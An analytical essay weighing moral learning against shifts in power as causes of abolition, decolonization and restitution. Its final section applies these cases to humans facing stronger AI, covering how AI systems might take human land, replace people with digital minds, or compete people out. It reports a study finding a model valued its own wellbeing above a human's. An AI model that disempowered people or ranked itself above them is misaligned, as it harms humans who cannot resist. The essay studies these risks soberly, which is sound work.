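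A further objection is that people measure progress by today's standards, so any society's history will look like an advance towards its own values, with some detours. In the same discussion guzey asked, "How do you distinguish consistent moral progress from consistent moral regress?" Huemer's best answer is that liberal values run against the biases one would expect evolution and culture to produce, such as favouring one's own group and admiring conquest. This gives people who do not already hold liberal values a reason to trust them, though a critic can reply that Huemer chose which biases to count.

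Present practices may also look bad later. According to an article that Gwern quotes, the American government had confirmed 935 instances of sexual abuse in detention in 2008, but a fuller study later estimated that there were 216,000 victims that year. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that future generations will abhor prisons, since many people would choose twenty lashes over four years in a cell.

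The objection about standards weakens Huemer's argument more than it weakens the study of causes. Anthis and Paez defined an expansion of the moral circle without assuming that it was good, and whether conviction or revolt ended slavery in Jamaica does not depend on whether liberalism is true. But Huemer's argument depends on the change in conviction being a discovery, because only then would reasoners with a different history be likely to reach the same view.

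### Abolition as an accident

*Reclaiming Moral Capital*, a blog post about MacAskill's interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, quotes him calling abolition "at least arguably" a significantly contingent event, meaning that it might not have happened. He stressed that slavery was central to the British economy, that abolition was costly, and that campaigners had to fight for it.

Brown, whose work supports much of this argument, told Asterisk that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century despite industrialisation. He rejected the idea, which he attributed to Marx, that advanced societies simply outgrow slavery. He thinks that if Thomas Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one. He added that nobody can know what would have happened.

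Brown's further claim that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force is too strong. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue won their freedom in a revolt, and the French Convention abolished slavery in 1794, while France was at war with Britain. Several northern American states had begun to free their slaves before 1807. But Britain did force or pressure many governments to give up the slave trade, which weakens Huemer's argument from convergence. Huemer lists abolition dates for 49 countries. If many of them copied or obeyed the same power, the list contains far fewer than 49 independent pieces of evidence. Astronomers in different countries, by contrast, can check the age of the Earth for themselves.

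MacAskill's argument supports one part of the convergence argument and weakens another. If slavery would not have ended without the campaigners, moral conviction changed history. But if their movement depended on a colonial war, a small Protestant sect and a few ambitious individuals, other knowledgeable societies might never have produced a similar movement.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most clearly over peoples with no leverage, costly concessions, reversals, and the order of events.

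| | Moral learning | Safety and abundance | Power shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peoples with no leverage | Gain recognition once others understand their situation | Gain recognition while the strong feel secure | Gain little that costs the strong anything |
| Costly concessions | Happen, and grow as conviction spreads | Happen in good times | Happen only when holding on would cost more |
| Reversals | Are rare and brief | Follow fear or scarcity, real or imagined | Follow a loss of leverage by the weak |
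| Order in time | Argument, then law, then conduct | Security and wealth, then concern | Revolt, war or falling profit, then concession |

MacAskill's view instead predicts that societies with similar wealth and education will diverge when one happens to have a movement and another does not. Britain and the Netherlands diverged in this way.

### The cases compared

The table applies these predictions to the cases. In the last column, "learning" means that moral conviction explains the result better, "power" means that a shift in leverage or cost explains it better, and "both" means that neither alone would probably have been enough. These are judgements, and some could reasonably go the other way.

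| Case | Weaker people's own leverage | What the stronger party gave up | What came shortly before | Later reversal | Better explained by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slave trade, 1807–67 | None in Britain | About 1.8% of national income a year by one estimate; 5,000 lives | Petitions, Trafalgar, a new government | Slave-grown sugar admitted on equal terms, 1846 | Learning |
| Saint-Domingue, 1791–1804 | Armed revolt | An army and France's richest colony | Revolt and foreign war | Bonaparte's attempt to restore slavery, 1802 | Power |
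| Haiti's indemnity, since 1825 | Little | Nothing repaid so far | French warships in 1825 | None | Power |
| British Caribbean, 1833–38 | Revolt, and fear of another | £20 million, paid to owners | Jamaican revolt, wider vote | None | Both |
| United States, 1861–77 | Flight and army service | Owners' slaves, without compensation | Civil war | Land and votes lost | Both |
| Brazil, 1888 | Flight from estates | Workers whom many planters could no longer hold | Mass escapes | None | Both |
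| India, Indonesia, Algeria, Portuguese Africa | Mass movements or armed revolt | Colonies that were mostly still valuable | War, debt or foreign pressure | None | Power |
| Kenya, 1952–63 | A defeated revolt, and fear of another | A colony it could still hold | Killings at Hola | None | Both |
| Small colonies such as Tuvalu | None | Almost nothing | New norm at the UN | None | Learning |
| Chagos Islands, 1965–2026 | Almost none; Mauritius had more | Nothing yet | Court opinion of 2019 | Treaty stalled, 2026 | Power |
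| Land promises of 1763 and 1840 | Military strength, later lost | Little, since settlers ignored the limits | Frontier war, or few settlers | Yes, as settlers multiplied | Power |
| Native title since 1973 | Lawsuits | Mostly remote land, small payments | Decades of claims | Narrowed by parliaments, 1998 and 2004 | Learning |
| Japanese American internment, 1988 | Few votes, a failing lawsuit | $1.6 billion | A long campaign | None | Learning |
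| Other state apologies | Lawsuits and some votes | Usually little | Lawsuits, new governments | Some calls to retract | Both |
| Kenyan torture survivors, 2013 | English courts | £19.9 million | Two defeats in court | Larger claim dismissed, 2018 | Power |
| Germany's offer to Namibia, 2021 | Little | €1.1 billion offered, none paid by May 2025 | Six years of talks | None | Learning |
| Bronzes from Germany and the Netherlands | Little | Ownership of some objects | Criticism of museums | None | Learning |
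| Caribbean claims, 2013–26 | Votes in the UN and Commonwealth | Talks, and £40 million not counted as reparations | Joint diplomatic pressure | None | Power |

Power better explains seven of the eighteen cases, learning better explains six, and the other five need both. These totals mean little by themselves, because one row covers four large wars or independence movements and another covers a few museums. How much the stronger party gave up is more informative. In four of the six cases that favour learning (Tuvalu, native title, the German offer and the bronzes), it gave up little. Congress took a political risk over the internment payments, but they were a tiny part of federal spending, and the recipients were mostly American citizens. The campaign against the slave trade is the only case in which the stronger party gave up a great deal and the victims had no leverage of their own.

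The moral-learning explanation therefore passes one hard test, and the power-shift explanation fails one. This shows that conviction can move a powerful state to act at great cost, but not that it usually does.

Reversals also fit poorly with the idea of steady learning. Settlers took land that the Crown had promised to protect, Southern states took the vote from black citizens, and Australian and New Zealand legislators cut back rights that courts had recognised. But some principles have lasted. France abolished slavery again in 1848 and kept it abolished, and Southern states restored white rule without restoring legal slavery. People seem to have learned to reject certain practices more securely than they learned to protect the peoples who had suffered from them.

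Buchanan and Powell's view is strongest in explaining reversals and the timing of the 1807 Act. Bills to end the slave trade failed while Parliament feared revolution, and one passed after the navy had made the empire safer. In October 2026 the Conservatives won British Columbia's election after promising to repeal the province's indigenous rights act. Part of their support came from fears about private property after the Cowichan ruling of 2025. Those fears were exaggerated in the way Buchanan and Powell describe, since the Cowichan had not asked the court to cancel any private title.

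Buchanan and Powell's view does worse on emancipation and decolonization. France in 1794 and the United States in 1863 freed enslaved people during desperate wars because they needed soldiers. Britain left India when it was deep in debt, then ran the Kenyan camps and expelled the Chagos islanders when it was richer than it had ever been. Buchanan and Powell could answer that freeing people to win a war is strategy, not moral concern, and France did restore slavery once it had peace with Britain. If so, their theory explains how people feel about outsiders better than what governments do.

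Moral arguments came long before nearly every concession, as the moral learning explanation predicts. But the concession usually came within a few years after a revolt, a war, a lawsuit or an extension of the vote. Arguments can explain which changes people eventually wanted, though rarely when those changes happened.

### Peoples who did not survive to make a claim

The table has a selection bias, however its cases are labelled. Only a people that survives can sue, vote, negotiate or receive an apology, so any list of concessions omits peoples who disappeared before anyone recognised their rights.

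Suppose an empire conquers ten peoples of 10,000 each. Four die out within fifty years, and the other six shrink to 3,000 each. A century later the state returns land to five of the six. That is 83 per cent of the surviving peoples but 50 per cent of those conquered. The land goes to 15,000 people, compared with the 100,000 the empire conquered.

Some peoples did not survive to seek restitution or an apology. Shanawdithit, the last known member of the Beothuk people of Newfoundland, died in 1829, eight years before a committee of the British Parliament declared that native peoples had an "incontrovertible right" to their soil. No Beothuk nation exists to claim land in a Canadian court. Zoodsma and Schaafsma counted 329 state apologies, but no one can know how many more states would have made if anyone had been left to ask for them.

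The effect makes moral progress look more complete than it was. It also removes the best test of moral learning, which is whether conviction alone restrains a stronger party when the weaker people has no leverage. Peoples without leverage were the most likely to disappear before the stronger party's conscience had developed. The survivors tended to be numerous, to live on land that settlers did not want, or to have allies.

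Earlier harm can also reduce what a state must give up when it later recognises its victims' rights. Settlement had already broken the continuity that the Yorta Yorta needed to prove, and majority rule favoured settlers wherever they outnumbered the people they had displaced. Britain compensated only a small fraction of the Kenyans it had detained, after many of the others had died. A state that waits until few claimants remain may therefore appear generous towards them.

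The bias hardly affects the decolonization cases, because most colonized peoples of Asia and Africa survived. It matters far more for indigenous land and for slavery, where most of the people whom slavers took from Africa died before emancipation. Those who died without children have no descendants to claim on their behalf.

### Where the explanations combine

People who ask whether conscience or power caused a concession often assume that one of them was enough. Let V be what a government gains by continuing to dominate a people, C the harm that those people and their allies can do to it, and M the harm it suffers by defying moral opinion at home, from ministers' own discomfort to lost votes. The government gives way when C + M is greater than V.

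Suppose that holding on is worth 100 to the government (V) and carries a moral cost of 30 (M). If the weaker people can impose no cost of their own, the total cost is 30 and the government holds on. If they can impose a cost of 80, the total is 110 and it gives way. Without the moral cost, the same resistance would have fallen short at 80. Neither cost is enough alone, so it makes little sense to ask which one was the real cause. British emancipation in 1833 was probably a case of this kind, since neither revolt nor campaigning had succeeded alone.

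Moral opinion can be enough when the powerful have little to lose, as with Tuvalu's independence and the return of the Benin Bronzes. The slave trade was very valuable to Britain, and the captives could do nothing there to make it harder to continue, so the moral pressure to end it had to be enormous. It became strong enough through fear of divine punishment, resentment of the planters and finally the votes of Dissenters.

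Conscience and leverage also affect each other. Huemer is right that a Gandhi who defied Genghis Khan would probably have died at once. Peaceful protest puts pressure on rulers only if they, their soldiers or their voters are unwilling to have every protester killed. In Brazil, army officers asked the regent not to use troops to catch runaways. Their conscience gave enslaved people more leverage, because escape became a much more effective form of resistance. Resistance can also strengthen appeals to conscience. The Jamaican revolt and the reprisals after it gave British campaigners testimony that they could put before Parliament.

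Moral argument can also set the terms on which a weakened power gives way. Britain was losing its hold on much of its empire by the 1950s, but the principle of self-determination helped ensure that its colonies became states with seats at the UN instead of passing to another empire, as conquered colonies often had. Power also affects the terms. In 1833 Parliament accepted the abolitionists' view that slavery must end, but it compensated the planters, who had influence, and not the people they had enslaved.

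Some cases fit neither explanation well. The captives' lack of leverage is evidence against explaining the campaign against the slave trade as a shift in power. But steady moral learning does not explain why Parliament opened the British market to slave-grown sugar in 1846, while British sailors were still dying on patrols against the trade.

The Chagos treaty fits neither explanation well. The power-shift explanation would not predict that Britain would give up sovereignty and pay a much weaker country after a court opinion that did not bind it. Moral learning should have put the islanders Britain had expelled first, but Britain gave them no place in the agreement. Legal risk to the military base on the islands explains part of this, but that risk existed only because other states and judges took the principle of decolonization seriously.

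Australia's apology in 2008 raises the opposite difficulty. Kevin Rudd apologised to a small minority with little power, and voters largely approved. The number of Indigenous children in state-arranged care then roughly doubled. Moral learning explains the apology, and the children's lack of power may explain why so little followed. Neither explains how a government could sincerely regret separating families and then separate so many more, unless officials saw the new removals as a different kind of act because they were meant to protect children, which earlier officials had also believed they were doing.

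## What the record implies for humans living with stronger AI

If AI systems became much stronger than people, humans would be the weaker party, as colonized and enslaved peoples once were. Some writers find the history of abolition and decolonization reassuring, and expect more intelligent agents to be more ethical, or at least to prefer trading with people to conquering them.

### Does intelligence make agents kinder?

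Scott Sumner, an American macroeconomist, argued in 2025 at LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers in California, that agents tend to become more ethical as they become more intelligent. He was cautiously optimistic that this would hold for AI systems more intelligent than humans. He was speaking with Nate Soares, who argues that companies should not build such systems at all. Educated societies have committed terrible crimes, which is a problem for Sumner's argument. Doom Debates' *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025), a podcast debate with Sumner at the same gathering, has a section titled "The Nazis as an Outlier in History".

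Sumner follows the philosopher Richard Rorty, for whom moral truth depends on a society's history. He also thinks an AI system that did not share its makers' values would probably have better ethics than one that did. An AI built by Nazis, for example, would sympathise more with Jews if it had not absorbed Nazi aims. Present-day societies probably make moral mistakes too, and a wiser system might correct them.

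In his reply, *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), the blogger Peter McCluskey gives a probability of more than 90 per cent that the dominant agents of the future will cooperate, in part because their ethics will be at least as advanced as ours. He is much less sure that they will cooperate with humans.

Colonial history supports the distinction. No African ruler took part in the Berlin conference of 1884–85, where diplomats from fourteen governments cooperated well with one another, settling rules for claiming African territory and promising to help suppress slavery.

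McCluskey suggests looking at how humans treat cats and chickens, since the difference in intelligence is closer to the one that might separate people from advanced AI. It seems to him that greater human intelligence has not improved this treatment, though greater wealth has helped a little. Most people know about the ethical objections to factory farming but respond mainly to the price of chicken. He also thinks people protect animals partly to show other people that they are kind and trustworthy. Dogs serve this purpose better than octopuses because they show gratitude. He sees no obvious reason for a superintelligent AI to need such signals.

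Even a caring AI might not give people what they want. McCluskey notes that parents now restrict children's freedom to wander much more than they did when he was young, and he can imagine AI systems similarly keeping adults safe at the expense of their happiness. Colonial governments also claimed to protect people they did not allow to govern themselves.

Sumner's view also requires that understanding others leads to caring about them. Psychopaths are a useful test of this, because many can work out what other people feel but are usually unmoved by it. In 2013 the neuroscientist Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of people being caressed or hurt. Their brains responded less than other people's did, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked them to empathise. They were largely able to empathise but did not do so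 habitually.

Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong argue for the general point, known as the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Intelligence helps an agent predict the world and choose effective means, but it does not determine which goals are worth pursuing. Armstrong's example is a chess program, which would not begin to feed the hungry however strong it became at chess.

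The thesis has serious opponents. If moral truths are facts about the world, a more intelligent agent should be better at finding them, and some philosophers hold that nobody can fully grasp a moral reason without being at least somewhat motivated by it. Others point out that developers could never write down a complex final goal in full, so an advanced system would have to learn its goals. That learning involves reasoning about goals, which might let ethical considerations shape them. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung answers objections to the thesis and concludes that great intelligence alone does not guarantee morally adequate goals. He leaves open how hard it would be to design a system that has them.

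### Trading with a stronger party

Grace (2023) thinks that humans do not trade with ants because we cannot talk to them. Ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning places we cannot reach, and we would gladly give them sugar in return. Many people cite ants to dismiss the idea that powerful AI systems would trade with humans, but Grace thinks the comparison is misleading because AI systems and people will be able to talk, so they could make agreements that humans and animals cannot. But Grace also expects that people will eventually be less useful to AI systems than ants would be to us if they could talk.

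Optimists add that strong groups often trade with weaker ones. Large countries buy from small neighbours they could invade, and companies pay workers instead of enslaving them. They do this mainly because laws and institutions deter violence and make agreements reliable, so AI systems that respected property rights might live peacefully with people without caring about them.

Being able to talk or trade with the stronger party did not protect the weaker one in the past. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved. European colonists in North America bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans for generations, and for a time Massachusetts accepted wampum, Native American shell beads, as legal currency. Settlers still took most of the land once they were strong enough.

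Profitable trade may not be enough to protect humans from stronger AI. Suppose a person lives on a plot of land and sells an AI system work worth 10 units a year. The system could use the same land for solar panels worth 100 units a year. Trade benefits both of them, but the system would gain 90 units more by taking the land. It will keep trading only if resistance, punishment by other agents or its own moral objections outweigh that gain.

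The optimists' best answer is that other agents would punish an AI system for robbing people. AI systems would need secure property among themselves, and one that robbed people might frighten its trading partners. But a strong group can protect property among its own members while taking it from a weaker group. American courts protected settlers' titles against other settlers, yet held in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* that conquest could extinguish the tribes' rights. Australia's High Court did not decide until 1992 that equality before the law also covered native title, and by then much of the land had been lost.

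### The convergence that a good future would need

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers whether people in the far future will agree on what is good and bring it about. They ask how likely humanity is to reach a "mostly-great" future, one that achieves most of the possible value. In an earlier essay, they argued that very few futures meet this standard, so people are unlikely to reach one by luck.

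One way to reach it would be what they call widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, in which most people with power arrive at the correct moral view and act on it. These people would also have to want to do whatever is best, even if it turns out to be something they did not expect. Someone who wants to help the poor would not qualify if she would carry on after learning that something else was better.

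They consider past moral progress weak evidence that this will happen. The spread of liberal values may have been a single wave that could have gone differently, for example if Germany had won the Second World War. Industrial economies may also have rewarded societies that treated people as equals, and that reward could disappear when machines do the work. Or countries may simply have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely.

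They also argue that many groups gained better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading, which some future victims will be unable to do. Chickens cannot organise, and developers could design digital minds that never complain about their servitude. Humans facing stronger AI would be better placed because they could speak for themselves, but if their labour had lost its value, striking would put no pressure on anyone.

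Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that moral convergence might seem more likely if there are objective moral facts to discover, but they expect the true morality to strike most people as strange or even alien. If moral beliefs motivate by themselves, people may avoid learning a truth that would demand too much of them. If they don't, people may learn the truth and ignore it, as many already do when they accept that they ought to give more to charity but still give too little.

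If there are no moral facts, people have no common moral view to converge on. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect long reflection to drive people apart, especially once they can alter their own minds, just as two walkers who set out from the same place in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Even two people who both believe that only pleasure matters would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently, and without moral facts nothing makes them choose the same answers.

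Moorhouse and MacAskill's standard is much stricter than the one the convergence argument has to meet. AI systems could disagree about the best experiences and still agree not to harm people. They could leave humans the whole solar system and waste most of the value of other galaxies, which would fail the stricter standard but be a good result for the people alive.

Convergence could also go badly for humans. Suppose that AI systems all came to care equally about every being that can feel, and that the energy needed to keep one person alive could support a thousand happier digital minds. Impartial concern would then give the AI systems a reason to replace people. Even if stronger parties do come to care about weaker ones, as the convergence argument predicts, the weaker ones also need some assurance that they will not be sacrificed to increase total wellbeing.

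Several things could prevent convergence even among people who would otherwise reach it. Humanity could die out, or false ideas could spread because they are catchy. An early decision could limit what later generations can choose, which resembles the value lock-in that Anthis and Paez worry about. Competition could also shape the future without anyone choosing it. If AI systems multiply and compete for resources, the ones that use some of those resources to benefit people will grow more slowly.

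Competition may be a weaker threat than it seems if protecting people takes few resources. If a group of AI systems grows 1 per cent more slowly than its rivals because it supports humans, it will have doubled 99 times when they have doubled 100 times, and will be half their size. Growth that large would require far more resources than Earth has. A small, stable concern for people could therefore survive a long period of competition, though a rival could still attack those people or the group supporting them.

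Moorhouse and MacAskill think compromise is more likely than agreement to lead to a mostly-great future. A group with ordinary human values might take the Milky Way while a group that wants as much happiness as possible takes the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. The abolition of the British slave trade somewhat resembled this kind of compromise, since most members of Parliament cared less about the issue than the abolitionists did. If only some AI systems cared about people and the rest were indifferent, the caring ones might be able to secure people's safety through a similar compromise.

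Such bargains can fail. If most powerful agents want as many resources as possible, there is less to trade. An agent could also threaten to create something others find horrible unless they give in, and the result could be worse than no trade at all if it did so. A few agents could gain enough power to ignore everyone else. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future at 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be, provided that humanity survives. He says in a short summary, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, that he leaves aside the risk of vast suffering. His estimate is a considered guess about how much of its possible value the future will achieve, so it is weak evidence about the chance that AI systems will treat people decently.

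### What colonized peoples could fall back on

The peoples who won concessions usually had advantages that humans might lack against stronger AI. Most outnumbered their rulers, which is why France and Britain needed large forces to hold Algeria and Kenya. AI systems can be copied, so their number depends mainly on how many computer chips are available. Humans might still outnumber them, but a majority is less useful against opponents that can increase their numbers within days.

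Enslaved people got much of their power from being able to withhold their labour. The revolt in western Jamaica began as a strike, and in Brazil planters gave way when workers left the estates. AI systems might depend on people at first, since people still build power stations, mine metals and repair machines, but that dependence would shrink as robots took over the work. Humans would have the most leverage at the beginning, as the native nations of North America did before settlers outnumbered them. Promises made during that period would need a means of enforcement that outlasted it.

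Rival powers also helped the weak. Spain armed the insurgents of Saint-Domingue against France, and the United States pressured the Dutch into leaving Indonesia. Humans might find allies among AI systems with different goals. But a patron helps for its own reasons and may stop, as Britain did when it abandoned its Native American allies to the United States in 1783.

The conquerors and the conquered also belonged to one species and felt pain and grief in the same way, so British audiences could imagine themselves in the place of an enslaved man or woman. Brazilian officers who did not want to hunt runaways were responding partly to fear they could recognise. An AI system has no childhood and may not feel anything like pity. Even among humans, though, shared psychology was a weak protection, and it did not save the Herero and Nama from German troops.

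Human generations also replace each other. Many opponents of abolition never changed their minds, but when they died, people who had grown up with different ideas took their seats in Parliament. A successful AI system could keep the same goals indefinitely and pass them to every copy. This would be a great advantage if those goals included concern for people, but otherwise people could not wait for a kinder generation to replace it.

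The weaker parties in the record often had more to bargain with than humans might have with stronger AI. Peoples who had little to bargain with, such as the Chagos islanders, are a closer comparison, and they usually did worse.

Humans would have one advantage over colonised peoples, because AI systems could expand into deserts, orbit or other planets, whereas colonists wanted the land that indigenous peoples lived on. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy, so a civilisation that could use the rest would lose very little by leaving the Earth alone. That does not ensure it would do so. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would bring in around $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year. They therefore give away about 6 per cent of that income, although their fortunes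 are far larger than they need. An expanding AI civilisation would also start on Earth, where resources are closest.

### Teaching the stronger party beforehand

People are building the AI that may become stronger than they are, so they have a chance to educate it first. No colonized people had that chance. Indigenous Australians, for example, could not educate British settlers before the settlers sailed. Language models learn first from huge collections of text, much of which condemns slavery and conquest. Developers then train them further, such as by rewarding answers that human judges prefer.

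Training an AI system on human texts may not make it care about others. Those texts include centuries of arguments for conquest, and a system can learn that slavery is wrong the way a student learns an answer for an exam. The texts also show how humans treat animals when nobody can stop them. A system that learned its ethics from human conduct might conclude that the stronger party decides which beings count.

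More capable models tend to match human moral judgements more closely. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) attributes this largely to deliberate safety training. Models that never had this training, or later lost it, do not match human judgements in the same way, so the correlation could weaken if competitive pressure leads companies to cut spending on safety. The paper also reports that people infer moral competence and moral motivation from machine intelligence. People who make this inference may see less need for the training that produces the good behaviour.

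If training works, it will protect people without confirming the convergence argument, because the concern will have come from developers who used their power to shape the systems while they still had it. This would resemble the way parents and schools taught children who had never owned anyone to reject slavery.

Several experiments in 2025 tested whom language models favour. In one, Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Kazuhiro Takemoto gave 52 models the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail, and compared their answers with those of human respondents. Among openly released models, larger ones came closer to human preferences, but newer versions of a model did not always improve on older ones. The experiment measured agreement with people about which humans and animals to save, not whether a model would value humans over itself.

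For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes and worked out a scale of value that fitted the choices. More capable models chose more consistently. On this scale, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, valued lives in some countries much more than lives in others, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. However, the scale depends on forced choices between hypothetical outcomes. In another 2025 paper, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the values models express in such surveys can change with the format of the question.

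Walter Laurito and colleagues asked models to choose between consumer products, academic papers and films, using descriptions written either by people or by a language model. The models tended to prefer the items that a language model had described. They may only favor a familiar style, but this could still disadvantage people if models were choosing whom to hire or buy from.

None of these experiments gave a model the power to harm anyone for its own benefit, so they are much weaker evidence about the behavioural circle than about the attitudinal one. The two can differ for a long time, as when Britons disapproved of slavery for decades before they acted against it.

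### Delay against the speed of harm

Even if stronger agents eventually come to care about weaker ones, they must do so in time to help them. A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers illustrates this.

Suppose harm halves what a people has left every *h* years until recognition stops it after *L* years. The share left is then 2^(−*L/h*). With *h* = 30 and *L* = 120, four halvings leave one sixteenth, so a people of 10,000 would have 625 members left.

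If AI made everything happen 1,000 times faster, harm would halve what is left every eleven days, and recognition would arrive after forty-four days. That is still four halvings, so one sixteenth would remain. Faster moral progress helps the weaker party only if it speeds up more than the harm does.

| Case | Time for harm to halve what is left | Delay before recognition | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
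| Starting case | 30 years | 120 years | 6.25 per cent |
| Both 1,000 times faster | 11 days | 44 days | 6.25 per cent |
| Only recognition 10 times faster | 30 years | 12 years | 76 per cent |
| Only harm 10 times faster | 3 years | 120 years | about one trillionth |
| Harm 1,000 times faster, recognition 100 times faster | 11 days | 14 months | about one trillionth |
| Concern in place from the start | any | none | 100 per cent |

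To save 90 per cent, recognition must come within about 15 per cent of the halving time, which is four and a half years in the starting case. A trillionth of the world's eight billion people is less than one person, so in two of these cases nobody would be left to receive an apology.

Real harm does not continue at a constant rate. Between the mid-1830s and 1853 the Aboriginal population of what is now Victoria halved roughly every seven and a half years. At that pace nobody would have been left by the *Mabo* ruling in 1992, but the population survived and later grew, partly because the worst killing and the first epidemics ended. The formula also treats every loss as permanent, although land can be returned and populations can recover.

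The speed of harm and the speed of recognition may depend on different things. Machines could take resources as fast as they could build the equipment. In the past, recognition often depended on the victims' own efforts, which proceed at human speed. Eddie Mabo and Galarrwuy Yunupingu both died before courts ruled in their favour. If AI systems had to wait for people to organise, testify and persuade them, harm could speed up far more than recognition did. Recognition might keep pace if the systems could reach the same conclusions by their own reflection.

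Training AI systems to care about people before the systems become powerful is an attempt to eliminate the delay between gaining power over people and recognizing their moral claims. In measuring that delay, however, recognition counts only from the day conduct changes, so an unenforced promise like the Royal Proclamation of 1763 would not count.
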